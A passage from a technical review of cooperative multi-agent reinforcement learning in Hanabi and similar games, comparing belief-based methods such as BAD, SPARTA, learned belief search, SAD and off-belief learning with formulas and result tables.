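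new belief that position *i* holds type *f* ∝ (copies of *f* left − expected copies of *f* in the other positions) × (1 if the hints allow *f* there, otherwise 0)

For Bob's card, the red 5 now gets 1 − 1 = 0, so the card must be the red 4. When positions are less certain, correcting the probabilities for one changes the expected copies for the others, so the program repeats the calculation. During training, it ran the calculation 100 times per update.

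The program also uses the move itself to update the belief. It draws 15,000 possible views from the current belief and keeps the first 3,000 legal ones. Some are illegal because the program draws each position separately, so a view can contain more copies of a card than the deck does. The program then applies the rule to each of these 3,000 views and checks how often the rule gives the move the player made. For example, with invented percentages, if the rule gives that move in 80% of the views where the newest card is a red 1, but in only 10% of the views where it is a blue 3, the program multiplies the weights of those two types by 0.8 and 0.1. It then corrects for double counting again. Finally, it mixes in 1% of the belief based only on grounded information, which keeps the calculation stable.

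The approximation loses any connection between cards. If two cards each have a 50% chance of being playable, and a move reveals that they are either both playable or both unplayable, each card still has a 50% chance afterwards. The factorised belief therefore stays the same and doesn't record the link between them.

### BAD's results with two players

Foerster and colleagues compared BAD with two handwritten bots and two recurrent networks that received grounded beliefs as input, one with the correction for double counting and one without. The table shows average scores over 100,000 test games, or 25,000 for FireFlower, with teams keeping their points after losing their third life.

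| Two-player agent | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot, handwritten | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower, handwritten | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Recurrent network, uncorrected belief | 23.62 | 36.5% |
| Recurrent network, corrected belief | 23.92 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 24.17 | 58.6% |

Under the official zero-score rule, BAD averaged 23.92, SmartBot 22.99 and FireFlower 22.56. BAD had not trained under that rule.

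Correcting the grounded belief raised the recurrent network's score by 0.30, and switching to BAD added another 0.26. The second gain can't be attributed to interpreting teammates' moves alone, because BAD also explores with whole rules and uses a network without memory, which relies on the belief for the history. Foerster and colleagues also measured the belief directly and found that BAD's had about 40% less uncertainty about the hidden cards than one based only on hints and card counts, so a good part of what the players knew came from conventions. For instance, a hint of red or yellow usually meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played that card next more than 80% of the time.

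David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, studied some of BAD's games and found that the agent played very strongly early on but made a few clear mistakes near the end. In one game that was almost won, a player gave a hint whose main effect was to make the partner's belief less accurate. The partner then discarded a 4 that the team could still have used.

### Where more hands make BAD more expensive

All of BAD's Hanabi results are for two players. Foerster and colleagues hoped to apply it to larger teams later.

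Some parts of the computation would grow only a little with five players instead of two. The factorised belief would grow from 250 numbers to 500, and the number of possible moves from 20 to 48, because a player can hint to any of four teammates. Sampling would become much harder. A view covers 5 cards in a two-player game and 16 in a five-player game, so many more of the sampled views would need more copies of a card than the deck has, and 3,000 legal views would cover a far smaller share of the possibilities. The network would also have to learn sensible moves for many more views.

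The factorised belief causes another problem that appears only with three or more players. The best handwritten strategies for these teams use hat-coding, in which one hint gives information to every teammate at once. In a simplified version, Ann looks at the newest cards of Bob and Carl. She names a colour if both cards are playable or neither is, and a rank if exactly one is. Bob can see Carl's card, so he can work out whether his own is playable, and Carl can do the same. An onlooker who sees neither card learns only whether both have the same status. If each card was equally likely to be playable or not, BAD's factorised belief would not change, so by Carl's turn the program would have no record of what the hint implied. This is an inference from BAD's design, not a test result. It suggests that the approximation would rule out some of the conventions that help larger teams most. A two-player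 test could not reveal the problem, because there is only one teammate to inform.

The approximations cause trouble even in small games. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, report that BAD struggles with games small enough to solve by trying every strategy. They also tested the underlying idea without approximations on six tiny Hanabi-style games. A Q-learner that used the exact public belief and chose whole rules solved all six, while the best of five ordinary multi-agent learners solved four.

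Their own method, CAPI, generates many candidate rules, calculates exactly what each would reveal, and trains its network toward the best one. It found the best strategy in most runs of two games with up to tens of thousands of states, but it can't handle games as large as Hanabi.

### SPARTA: searching with an exact belief

Search avoids the problem of learning over rules. In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020), the players agree in advance on a complete strategy, called a blueprint, which can be trained or written by a programmer. The method, SPARTA, then searches for better moves during the game.

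In single-agent search, one player searches and everyone else follows the blueprint. The searcher keeps a list of every hand it might hold, with its exact probability. When a teammate moves, the searcher removes every hand for which the blueprint would have chosen a different move. On its own turn, the searcher samples hands from the list for each legal move and simulates the rest of the game with everyone following the blueprint. It then chooses the move with the highest average score.

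After at least 100 simulations per move, the program saves time by no longer simulating moves that are clearly worse than the best one. It departs from the blueprint only if the expected gain is more than 0.05 points. These measures cut the number of simulations by a factor of ten.

The exact list is practical because it covers only the searcher's own hand. In a two-player game it has at most about 10 million entries, and hints quickly shorten it. With four or five players, each player holds fewer cards, so the list starts out shorter and this part of the calculation is easier.

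Lerer and colleagues prove that search can't lower the expected score by more than an error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows:

score with search − blueprint score ≥ −2*T*Δ|*A*| / √*N*

Here *T* is the length of the game, Δ is the range of possible scores, |*A*| is the number of moves, and *N* is the number of simulations per decision. For a game with 65 turns, 25 points and 20 moves, the bound with 10,000 simulations allows an error of 650 points, which is more than the 25 points available, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence that search helps in Hanabi comes from the scores.

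### Why it is harder for everyone to search

Only one player can use this method. If Ann searches, she may depart from the blueprint. If Bob also searches and assumes that Ann followed the blueprint, he will misread her moves and form a wrong belief. Lerer and colleagues found that performance was poor when players searched independently.

In multi-agent search, the other players work out which move Ann's search would have produced. They don't know what she saw, so they must repeat her search for every view she might have had. Ann must do this too, because the others' later decisions depend on what she would have done with different information. In two-player Hanabi, one move can require up to 10 million searches.

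Lerer and colleagues therefore set a limit on the number of views for which the players repeat a search, and the players can wait if the number is too high. Suppose Ann searches on the first turn and gives Bob a hint that reduces the possible views from 10 million to 100,000. Later events reduce the number further, and once it falls below the limit, everyone repeats Ann's search and corrects their beliefs. Until then, only Ann can search, and the others follow the blueprint.

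Raising the limit allows more searching at a rapidly growing cost. The table shows what happened in two-player games when SmartBot supplied the blueprint.

| Limit on the number of views | Turns with search | Simulations per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one player searches) | 50% | 150,000 | 24.21 |
| 80 | 56% | 3 million | 24.30 |
| 400 | 65% | 13 million | 24.40 |
| 2,000 | 77% | 52 million | 24.46 |
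| 10,000 | 86% | 180 million | 24.48 |

With the highest limit, the team used more than 1,000 times as many simulations as a single searcher and gained another 0.27 points.

Larger teams make this much worse, because a team that repeats the search has to consider all the cards the searcher can see, and each added player increases their number. A single searcher has to consider the cards they can't see, which are fewer in a large team. Lerer and colleagues therefore ran multi-agent search only with two players.

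### Search scores by team size

Lerer and colleagues applied SPARTA to the strongest trained policies of the time, from Hu and Foerster's work on the Simplified Action Decoder. A team that lost all its lives scored zero. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) gives the scores for SPARTA with WTFWThat, a handwritten hat-coding bot.

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
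|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAD | 23.92 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Trained policy without search | 24.08 | 23.99 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| Trained policy, one player searches | 24.53 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 |
| Trained policy, all players search | 24.61 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Hat-coding bot with SPARTA | not listed | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

With two players, the score rose from 24.08 to 24.61 and the share of perfect games from 56.1% to 75.5%. A single searcher improved the score by 0.45 with two players, 0.62 with three, 0.68 with four and 0.90 with five. The gain grew with team size even though the searcher makes half the moves in a two-player game and only a fifth in a five-player game, probably mainly because the trained policies for larger teams left more room for improvement. Search recovered between 45% and 61% of the points missing from a perfect 25, with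 no steady trend across team sizes.

Exact beliefs therefore helped at every team size, but they did not make up for a weaker blueprint. With five players, the trained policy with search scored more than a point lower than the hat-coding bot with search. The searcher's belief was exact in both cases, so the difference came from the conventions. SPARTA improves individual moves under the conventions it starts with, and it looks only one move ahead.

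Searching further ahead quickly takes too much computation. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes a search two moves ahead, one for each player in a two-player game. The second player needs a reply to each of about 20 possible first moves, which gives about 20²⁰ joint policies. The paper instead continues training the policy network during the game, starting from the current situation. This beat SPARTA slightly in ordinary two-player Hanabi and by more in a harder version with only two hint tokens.

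### Replacing the exact belief with a network

SPARTA's list of possible hands grows quickly with the size of a hand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced it with a neural network that predicts a player's own cards from their history. They trained the network on games played by the blueprint, in which the true hands are known. The network is autoregressive, which means that it predicts the cards one at a time, from oldest to newest, and takes its earlier guesses into account:

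P(hand | history) = P(*c*₁ | history) × P(*c*₂ | history, *c*₁) × … × P(*c*ₙ | history, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ₋₁)

Here *c*₁ is the oldest card and *n* is the number of cards in the hand. Unlike BAD's factorised belief, this one can represent connections between the cards in a hand. If the network predicts that the first card is the last red 5, it can lower the probability of a red 5 in every other position.

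Hu and colleagues also saved time by stopping each simulation after a fixed number of moves and using the blueprint's estimate of the final score. They redesigned the blueprint, too, so that its memory stores only public events. The program can then combine one shared memory with any imagined hand, whereas SPARTA has to replay the game from the beginning for each hand.

The most accurate version simulated 16 moves ahead, achieved 91% of SPARTA's improvement on average and ran 4.6 times faster than SPARTA. The fastest version simulated one move ahead, achieved 55% of the improvement and ran 35.8 times faster. These averages cover two-player games with blueprints of different strengths.

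Hu and colleagues also increased the number of cards in each hand. The times in the table are per game.

| Cards per hand | Blueprint | SPARTA | Learned Belief Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 seconds) | 24.48 (47 seconds) |
| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 seconds) | 24.76 (42 seconds) |
| 7, with four hint tokens | 23.67 | ran out of memory | 24.26 (58 seconds) |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because bigger hands make Hanabi easier and the seven-card game had fewer hint tokens.

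The learned belief was much more accurate than one based on hints and card counts, but less accurate than the exact belief, especially late in the game. Simulating to the end of the game gave slightly lower scores than simulating 16 moves. Hu and colleagues suspect that longer simulations reach situations that were rare in training, where the belief network is less reliable. The network failed to produce enough legal hands in 0.1% of games when simulations ran to the end, against 0.0083% with shorter simulations.

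The belief network also assumes that the other player follows the blueprint. When both players searched independently, which breaks this assumption, the score fell from 24.48 to 24.34. That was still above the blueprint's 24.08, so in this case the inaccurate beliefs removed only part of the benefit of search.

### Learned beliefs with more than two players

Hu and colleagues tested only two-player games but said the method would be straightforward to extend to any number of players. This is plausible for a single searcher, because the network has to predict only the searcher's own hand, which shrinks from five cards to four in the largest teams. The tests with six and seven cards show that the method can handle more hidden information, but they don't show how well it works with more teammates, who each see different cards and choose their moves accordingly.

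A later method, from *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023), searches using 10,000 samples from a learned belief network. It takes about 2 seconds per move, about a hundredth of the time that multi-agent SPARTA needs, and its scores were similar or better.

Sokota and colleagues then used a learned belief in teams of every size. Their system, Ataraxos, first trains a policy through self-play, then trains a belief network on games played by the finished policy. During play, it samples possible hidden cards from the belief network and simulates the candidate moves. Where SPARTA would switch to the move with the highest average result, Ataraxos treats the averages as new training data, makes one more learning update for the current decision only, and picks its move from the updated policy.

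Ataraxos set its Hanabi records with two, three, four and five players, and the two-player record took about a hundredth of the computing power of the previous best. The five-player game has more than 5 × 10²⁷ possible deals, so a learned belief and search can work together even when there are too many possible deals for any program to list. The record scores depend on the trained policy as well as the search, so we can't tell from them how much of the score at each team size comes from the belief.

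## Self-play experiments that train agents to form beliefs

SPARTA and similar programs calculate a belief at every move. A recurrent network can instead learn to keep the information it needs in memory, and researchers have tried to encourage this by changing what the agent learns from. After training, most of these agents only have to run their network, so they play quickly. But their training usually includes information that an ordinary learner never receives, so it is hard to tell whether a higher score comes from better beliefs or just from the extra training information.

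### Showing teammates the greedy action

Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) builds on Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the expected score for each possible action. The action with the highest estimate is the greedy action. During training, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε, and SAD shows the agent's teammates both the greedy action and the action it took.

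Suppose a player's newest card is playable with probability 0.3, and a teammate can only hint or discard. The teammate's greedy action is to hint if the card is playable and to discard if it isn't. If ε is 0.2, the teammate acts greedily 80% of the time and picks an action at random 20% of the time, so it hints with probability 0.9 when the card is playable and 0.1 when it isn't. After a hint, the player should therefore believe the card is playable with probability 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.79.

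| Exploration rate ε | Belief that the card is playable after a hint | Belief after a discard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In general, if *a*\*(*s*) is the teammate's greedy action in situation *s*, and |*A*| is the number of actions, the update is

P(*s* | *a*) ∝ P(*s*) × [(1 − ε) × (1 if *a* = *a*\*(*s*), otherwise 0) + ε/|*A*|]

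The last term keeps some probability on situations that the action should have ruled out. With SAD, teammates see the greedy action, so the term disappears and the player in the example reaches a belief of 1 or 0 at any exploration rate.

The size of this effect in Hanabi depends on the message. Hu and Foerster used exploration rates of 10% or less, and a two-player game has 20 actions, so a random action is rarely a particular hint. If a hint is the greedy action in 30% of situations, exploring at 10% lowers a teammate's belief that the situation is one of these only from 1 to 0.99. If it is the greedy action in just 1% of situations, the belief falls to 0.65. Exploration therefore weakens rare, specific messages most. With five players there are 48 actions, so a random action is less likely to match a given hint, but each player has to interpret four teammates' moves between turns. We can't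 tell from the formula alone whether SAD should help larger teams more.

Hu and Foerster first tested SAD on the small two-player game from the BAD experiments. SAD averaged 9.97 out of 10 over 100 seeds, compared with about 9.5 for the Q-learner without the extra input.

The SAD paper compares SAD with two baselines in Hanabi. In independent Q-learning, each player learns its own estimates and treats its teammates as part of the environment. In value decomposition, the players learn together, and the sum of their estimates has to match the team's score. SAD is value decomposition with the greedy action added. The table shows average scores over 13 training runs, with the percentage of perfect games in brackets.

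| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.77 (44%) | 23.02 (26%) | 21.99 (10%) | 20.60 (2%) |
| Value decomposition | 23.83 (45%) | 23.71 (41%) | 23.03 (24%) | 21.18 (2%) |
| SAD | 23.87 (48%) | 23.69 (41%) | 23.27 (29%) | 22.06 (7%) |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.02 (54%) | 23.56 (41%) | 22.78 (21%) | 21.47 (3%) |

Compared with value decomposition, the greedy action added 0.04 points with two players, nothing with three, 0.24 with four and 0.88 with five. With three and four players, switching from independent learning to value decomposition made a much larger difference than the greedy action did.

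Comparing value decomposition with SAD isolates the effect of the extra input well, because the learning method and network are otherwise the same. The comparison doesn't show how agents with beliefs differ from agents without them, since all four kinds of agent, including the baselines, received a computed belief about their own cards, based on hints and card counts. Sharper beliefs are a plausible explanation for SAD's gain, but Hu and Foerster didn't observe them. They measured scores, not what the networks represented.

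### Predicting the player's own cards

The last row of the table adds an auxiliary prediction loss. For each card in its own hand, the network predicts whether the card is playable, discardable or of unknown status. The training program checks these predictions against the true cards.

The auxiliary task helped only with two players, where it raised the average score by 0.15 and the share of perfect games from 48% to 54%. With three players the average score fell by 0.13, which could be chance, since the standard errors of the two averages are 0.07 and 0.05. It fell by 0.49 with four players and 0.59 with five, both more than twice the standard error of the drop. The best single runs show the same pattern. When Lerer and colleagues later chose policies to improve with SPARTA, only their two-player policy had trained with the auxiliary task.

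Hu and Foerster did not explain the reversal. With five players, runs with the auxiliary task varied less and were sometimes ahead during training, but finished with lower scores. Scores for three or more players were still rising when training stopped after 72 hours, so a longer run might have changed the gaps. The task might also have led the network to focus on the wrong information, though Hu and Foerster did not test this. A larger team gives the network more to track, such as what each teammate knows, but the network was the same size for every team and the extra loss covered only the player's own hand.

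This ablation isolates the effect of the prediction loss, since nothing else changed. It can't separate the effect of the belief from that of the extra training signal, because the signal here consists of the correct answers about the hidden cards. The two-player gain probably wasn't just faster learning, because scores had levelled off by the end of training.

Neither greedy actions nor an auxiliary task were necessary for high scores. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that a standard policy-gradient method without either one averaged at least as much as SAD at every team size, including 23.04 against 22.06 with five players. SAD with the auxiliary task scored higher than this method only with two players, at 24.02 to 23.89.

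### Predicting teammates in other games

A prediction loss can help groups of more than two agents. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained agents that can broadcast their internal state to one another. Each agent had to predict from this state how its teammates would move and how much reward they would collect. In one test, five agents had to find a prey on a grid with obstacles, in games of at most 40 steps. In another, three footballers tried to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. Huang and colleagues removed each prediction separately and both together.

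| Version | Five hunters: average steps (fewer is better) | Three attackers: share of attempts that score |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictions | 22.2 | 84% |
| Movement only | 24.5 | 73% |
| Reward only | 36.9 | 19% |
| Neither | 39.4 | 8% |

The predictions slowed each round of training by about 8%, so extra computing time can't explain such a large gain. But they also provided an extra training signal, and the agents without them hardly learned the task. The reward alone was therefore too weak to train this network, unlike in Hanabi, where plain learners already score above 20. The messages may also matter, because when agents broadcast their internal state, anything that improves one agent's state also improves what the others hear. Hanabi players can pass information only through their moves.

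Huang and colleagues also tested seven agents, on a larger map without obstacles. Their method needed 29.4 steps on average, compared with 30.8 for an earlier method that trains agents to reconstruct a map and between 44.7 and 53.5 for three communication methods without predictions about teammates. Such predictions can evidently still help with seven agents. Because the map and the team were both larger, we can't determine the effect of team size from these numbers.

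*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which independent learners were given an extra loss for predicting other players' positions and inventories. The loss didn't help, and in almost all cases it made the agents worse. The predictions still looked sensible when the researchers plotted them, so an agent can apparently learn to predict the others without learning to play better.

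Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, used the same approach with language models. In one task, two agents in Minecraft start on opposite sides of a damaged bridge. A small recurrent network, the belief network, follows each agent's observations and messages and is trained to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's next action. Chen and colleagues report that both predictions improved performance, and that the agents beat a version without the belief network. That version received only the text of the interaction, while the belief network also received the same kind of information in a structured form. The structured input may therefore explain part of the overall gain, though this problem doesn't affect the ablations of the two predictions.

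### Rewards based on what teammates believe

Another approach is to reward agents for changing or predicting beliefs. In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs and colleagues rewarded agents for giving hints that bring a teammate's beliefs closer to the truth. Each agent calculates a first-order belief about its own hand from hints and card counts, and a second-order belief about what a teammate thinks is in the teammate's hand. The teammate can see the agent's cards but the agent can't, so to estimate the teammate's belief, the agent assumes it holds its most likely hand and counts the remaining cards as the teammate would. Averaging over many possible hands would be more accurate, but it was slow, and using only a few hands led to low scores.

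The extra reward for agent *i* is

*r*ᵢ = max over teammates *j* of Σₖ [*W*(*c*ⱼₖ, *b*ⱼₖ before the action) − *W*(*c*ⱼₖ, *b*ⱼₖ after the action)]

Here *c*ⱼₖ is the true identity of teammate *j*'s card number *k*, and *b*ⱼₖ is agent *i*'s estimate of what *j* believes about that card. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Ann earns a reward if she tells Bob his card is red and estimates that this moves his belief toward the red 1 he actually holds. She can calculate this reward without breaking the rules because she sees Bob's cards. The training program multiplies the reward by a weight β and adds it to the game's reward.

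The baseline was Rainbow, a Q-learning method for which Bard and colleagues had published scores. All agents trained for 100 million steps, compared with billions for SAD, so their scores are much lower than those above.

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| First-order beliefs | 21.55 | 19.78 | 17.40 | 18.87 |
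| First- and second-order beliefs | 21.43 | 19.76 | 19.13 | 18.49 |

The agent with first- and second-order beliefs beat Rainbow by 0.8 points with two players, about 1.1 with three and four, and 3.2 with five. These results suggest the method helps the largest team most. The second-order beliefs don't explain the larger gain there, because they improved the average score only with four players and lowered it slightly with five.

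These comparisons are also uncertain because the paper doesn't state how many times each agent was trained. The published margins of error for the new agents cover only the variation from the cards dealt in 1,000 test games. A single lucky or unlucky training run could therefore produce a gap like the one with four players.

In the most informative experiment, an ablation, Fuchs and colleagues found that giving agents the nested beliefs as an input did not raise their scores above the baseline unless they also added the extra reward. They tried reward weights of 0, 2, 7 and 25, and 2 worked best. Performance fell sharply for weights above 10, perhaps because the agents spent all their hint tokens describing one another's hands and neglected to play cards.

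It is unclear how much theory of mind contributed, because the reward encourages informative hints, and a simpler bonus, such as one for each card that a hint identifies, might have done the same without any second-order belief. Fuchs and colleagues didn't test such a bonus. Their reward also counts only grounded information, so a hat-coding hint would be rewarded only for its literal content. The maximum in the formula means that only the teammate who learns most is counted. The reward may therefore help beginners to share information while giving larger teams no reason to develop their most efficient conventions.

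Oguntola and colleagues rewarded agents for predicting beliefs instead of improving them. Their game has two good agents, one adversary and two landmarks, one of them the target. The good agents do well if one of them is close to the target and the adversary is far from it. They receive a signal that depends on their distances to the target, but the adversary has to guess the target from how the others move. Each agent's first-order beliefs are about which landmark is the target and how much each agent's distance counts.

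Each agent also predicts the beliefs of all *K* agents, and its total reward is

*r* = *r*(task) − λ × (1/*K*) Σⱼ error(predicted belief of *j*, actual belief of *j*)

The weight λ sets how much the prediction counts. The error is a cross-entropy for discrete beliefs and a squared difference for continuous ones. To calculate the reward, the training program needs access to every agent's beliefs, including those of the opposing side, but the agents don't need this access after training.

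The baseline was the same policy-gradient method without belief predictions. The table gives average rewards over five seeds, and higher is better for each side.

| Belief training | Good agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| First-order for everyone | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| First-order for everyone, second-order reward for the good agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| First-order for everyone, second-order reward for the adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

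In each case the side with the second-order reward did better and its opponents did worse. Good agents with this reward sometimes swapped landmarks, which could confuse an adversary watching them. An adversary with the reward headed for a landmark more decisively. Agents with only the first-order predictions behaved much like the baseline.

All the agents in the last three rows share the first-order training, so comparing them isolates the effect of the second-order reward better than the Hanabi experiment does. The comparison doesn't show that the agents used their predictions when choosing actions, because the reward also draws them toward situations where others are predictable, which might help in this game for other reasons. The two sides also trained against each other, so the good agents in different rows faced different adversaries. Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary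 and were still extending the method to more agents. The formula averages over agents, so each agent's beliefs would count for less in a larger group. The total number of predictions would grow with the square of the group's size.

### Learning beliefs about beliefs

Moreno and colleagues trained networks to represent nested beliefs to a chosen depth. They number the orders from zero, so their "first-order" belief is a second-order belief in the terms used here. Each agent has two recurrent networks, one trained only on the reward and the other only on a prediction loss, and its policy uses the output of both.

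To learn a first-order belief, the second network predicts the hidden state. To learn a second-order belief, an agent needs to know what the other player believed. After a game, it runs its own network on the other player's observations and uses the resulting belief as the target. It therefore learns what it would have believed in the other player's place. The target is accurate only if the other player interprets events in the same way, which separately trained partners may not do.

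The main test was Running with Scissors, a two-player version of rock-paper-scissors on a grid. The players walk around collecting rocks, papers and scissors, and each sees only a small area nearby. The payoff depends on what both have collected, so a player should work out what the opponent is gathering and collect the item that beats it. The first-order belief covers how many items of each kind the players hold.

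Moreno and colleagues drew the two players in each game from a larger pool of three specialists that preferred one kind of item, three ordinary learners and one agent of the type under test. Over six training runs, agents with first-order beliefs and agents with second-order beliefs both clearly earned more than a plain agent. The researchers then put three agents of each belief type into the same pool. Over eight runs, the agents with second-order beliefs earned more than those with only first-order beliefs.

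These experiments control for network size better than the others. The plain agent had the same two networks as the belief agents, but the reward trained both, so it had more parameters for learning to act. Another baseline used its second network to predict the opponent's observations and actions, and it performed poorly, so adding a prediction task is not enough, and it matters what the agent predicts. But Moreno and colleagues chose the prediction target by hand, and their choice, the items in the players' collections, is exactly what determines the payoff. The belief agents were in effect told which hidden fact to learn, while the plain agent had to discover it from the reward.

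Agents learned second-order beliefs from groups of ten samples of the other player's belief. As a control, Moreno and colleagues reduced this to one sample, too few to show how certain the other player is. The advantage over first-order agents disappeared, and the second-order agents seemed to do slightly worse. The agents therefore needed a reasonably accurate second-order belief to benefit from it, and the added training loss alone doesn't account for the gain.

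Moreno and colleagues tested a third-order belief only in a toy game that adds a third player to their tiger example. The second player must predict whether the first will open a door or keep listening, or decline to guess. If it is close to the room, it hears whether the tiger growled and can predict confidently, but if it is far away, it hears nothing and should decline. The third player never hears the tiger but can see where the second player is, and must predict whether the second will make a guess. Agents trained with ten samples learned to solve this, but those trained with one sample failed badly.

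This shows that the network can represent a belief about a belief about a belief, but not that a player needs one to play the game. The third player can get every answer right with the simple rule of expecting a guess whenever the second player is close. A plain learner could discover that rule from rewards alone, but in this experiment the policy received its information through samples from the belief model, so a poor belief model made the task impossible. Moreno and colleagues did not compare the agents with a plain learner here, or with agents limited to shallower beliefs. They suggested Hanabi as a game where deeper beliefs might matter, but left that test to future work.

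## Cross-play experiments with off-belief learning

A prediction loss or an extra reward can improve an agent's beliefs about the partners it trains with, but neither stops a team from inventing private conventions, such as those that kept separately trained SAD agents from cooperating. In off-belief learning (OBL), Hu and colleagues fix in advance how an agent interprets its teammates' past actions, so a team can't give those actions a private meaning during training.

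### Separating the past from the future

An OBL agent works with two policies. The designers choose a reference policy, π₀, before training begins, and the agent interprets every past action as if π₀ had produced it. The agent learns the second policy, π₁, and expects everyone to follow it from the current turn onwards. The value it learns for an action *a* after a history *h* is

Q(*h*, *a*) = expected score still to come, if the hidden cards follow the π₀ belief given *h*, the agent takes *a* now, and everyone follows π₁ afterwards

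and it chooses its actions with the probabilities

π₁(*a* | *h*) = exp(Q(*h*, *a*)/*T*) / Σ exp(Q(*h*, *a*′)/*T*)

The sum runs over all possible actions *a*′. The temperature *T* is a small constant, so the best action gets almost all the probability unless another is nearly as good.

In self-play, the meaning of a hint and the response to it develop together, so chance decides which convention a team adopts. In OBL, the meaning comes from π₀, which doesn't change during training. The π₀ belief and the rules fully determine the value of each action on the last turn of a game. The values on the turn before depend on those values, and so on back to the first turn. If two actions are equally good, the formula gives them equal probability, so ties don't lead separate training runs to pick different ones.

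Hu and colleagues use this backward argument to prove that each π₀ and temperature *T* lead to exactly one π₁. Agents that calculate π₁ separately therefore play together as well as a team that trained together, whatever the number of players. Hu and colleagues also prove that in self-play π₁ scores at most *t*ₘₐₓ*T*/*e* lower than π₀, where *t*ₘₐₓ is the maximum number of turns and *e* is about 2.718. With a temperature of 0.01 and games of up to 65 turns, π₁ scores at most 0.24 points lower.

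### The cat-and-dog game

A small game illustrates the method. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob can't see it. Alice can switch a light on, leave it off, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for 1 point. In Forkel and colleagues' version, removing the barrier carries a 3-point penalty.

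Alice and Bob can agree that "on" means cat and "off" means dog, or the reverse, and score 10 every time. If they learned opposite codes, Bob always guesses wrong and they score −10, so a random pairing averages 0. Alice can instead remove the barrier so Bob can see the animal, which scores 10 − 3 = 7 with any partner who names the animal they see.

Suppose Alice and Bob learn by OBL, and π₀ picks actions at random. When Bob sees the light on, he assumes that Alice chose it at random, so the animal is still equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Guessing is worth 0 on average and declining is worth 1, so he declines. If he sees the animal, he names it. Alice expects Bob to act this way, so either light signal is worth 1 to her, the same as ending the game. Removing the barrier is worth 7, so she removes it.

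Alice's choice depends on treating the past and the future differently. The cognitive hierarchy is an older model of limited reasoning in which a level-1 agent plays the best response to a partner who always acts at random. A level-1 Alice expects Bob to pick one of his three options at random even when he can see the animal, for an average of (10 − 10 + 1)/3, or about 0.33 points. She would lose points by removing the barrier, so she ends the game for 1 point.

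Hu and colleagues ran an earlier version in which removing the barrier cost 5, so the best safe score was 5. They trained ten agents with each method and paired them all. The self-play agents scored 10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest. The level-1 OBL agents scored 5 with every partner. The level-1 cognitive-hierarchy agents ended the game, and the higher-level ones adopted one of the two incompatible codes without ever finding the barrier.

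The game has only two players, but private codes would be a bigger problem in a larger team. If a task required every player to read the light the same way, and each had learned one of the two codes at random, they would all have the same code half the time with two players, a quarter of the time with three and one time in sixteen with five.

### One training step in Hanabi

In the cat-and-dog game, a program can calculate the π₀ belief exactly. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues approximate it by training a belief model, the same kind of network as in Learned Belief Search, on games played by π₀.

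The agents then play ordinary games, but they don't learn from what happens in them. On each turn, the training program does the following:

1. The player whose turn it is chooses an action, which takes effect in the real game.
2. The belief model samples a hand for that player, given the player's history.
3. The program makes a copy of the game with the sampled hand in place of the real one, and applies the same action there.
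4. The teammates respond in the copy by following the current π₁. They see the sampled hand, so their moves may differ from those in the real game.
5. When the turn comes back to the first player, the program adds up the points scored in the copy and the network's estimate of what is still to come. This total is the learning target for the action in step 1.

With two players, the target is

*r*′ₜ + *r*′ₜ₊₁ + maxₐ Q(*h*′ₜ₊₂, *a*)

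where *r*′ₜ and *r*′ₜ₊₁ are the rewards for the player's move and the partner's reply in the copied game, and *h*′ₜ₊₂ is the player's history there when its next turn begins. The network changes its weights to bring its estimate for the original action closer to this target.

Suppose a team starts to use red hints only for playable cards, and a player with no other information receives one before anyone has played a red card. In the real games the hinted card is always the red 1, so an ordinary learner finds that playing it always works, and the convention grows stronger. OBL instead samples the card from the belief under random play, so it is the red 1 only about 30% of the time, and playing it in the copied game loses a life the other 70%. The player learns to wait for more information. Its teammate learns from copied games in which players wait, and so has a reason to name the rank as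 well.

Hu and colleagues point out that giving an ordinary learner the grounded belief as an input would not have this effect. The learner could still develop conventions, and the input would then no longer describe what the cards are likely to be. The SAD agents received such an input and still couldn't play with one another.

### Longer rollouts for larger teams

The program has to simulate every move up to the player's next turn, so the rollout covers two moves with two players and five with five. For *n* players the target becomes

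*r*′ₜ + *r*′ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*′ₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + maxₐ Q(*h*′ₜ₊ₙ, *a*)

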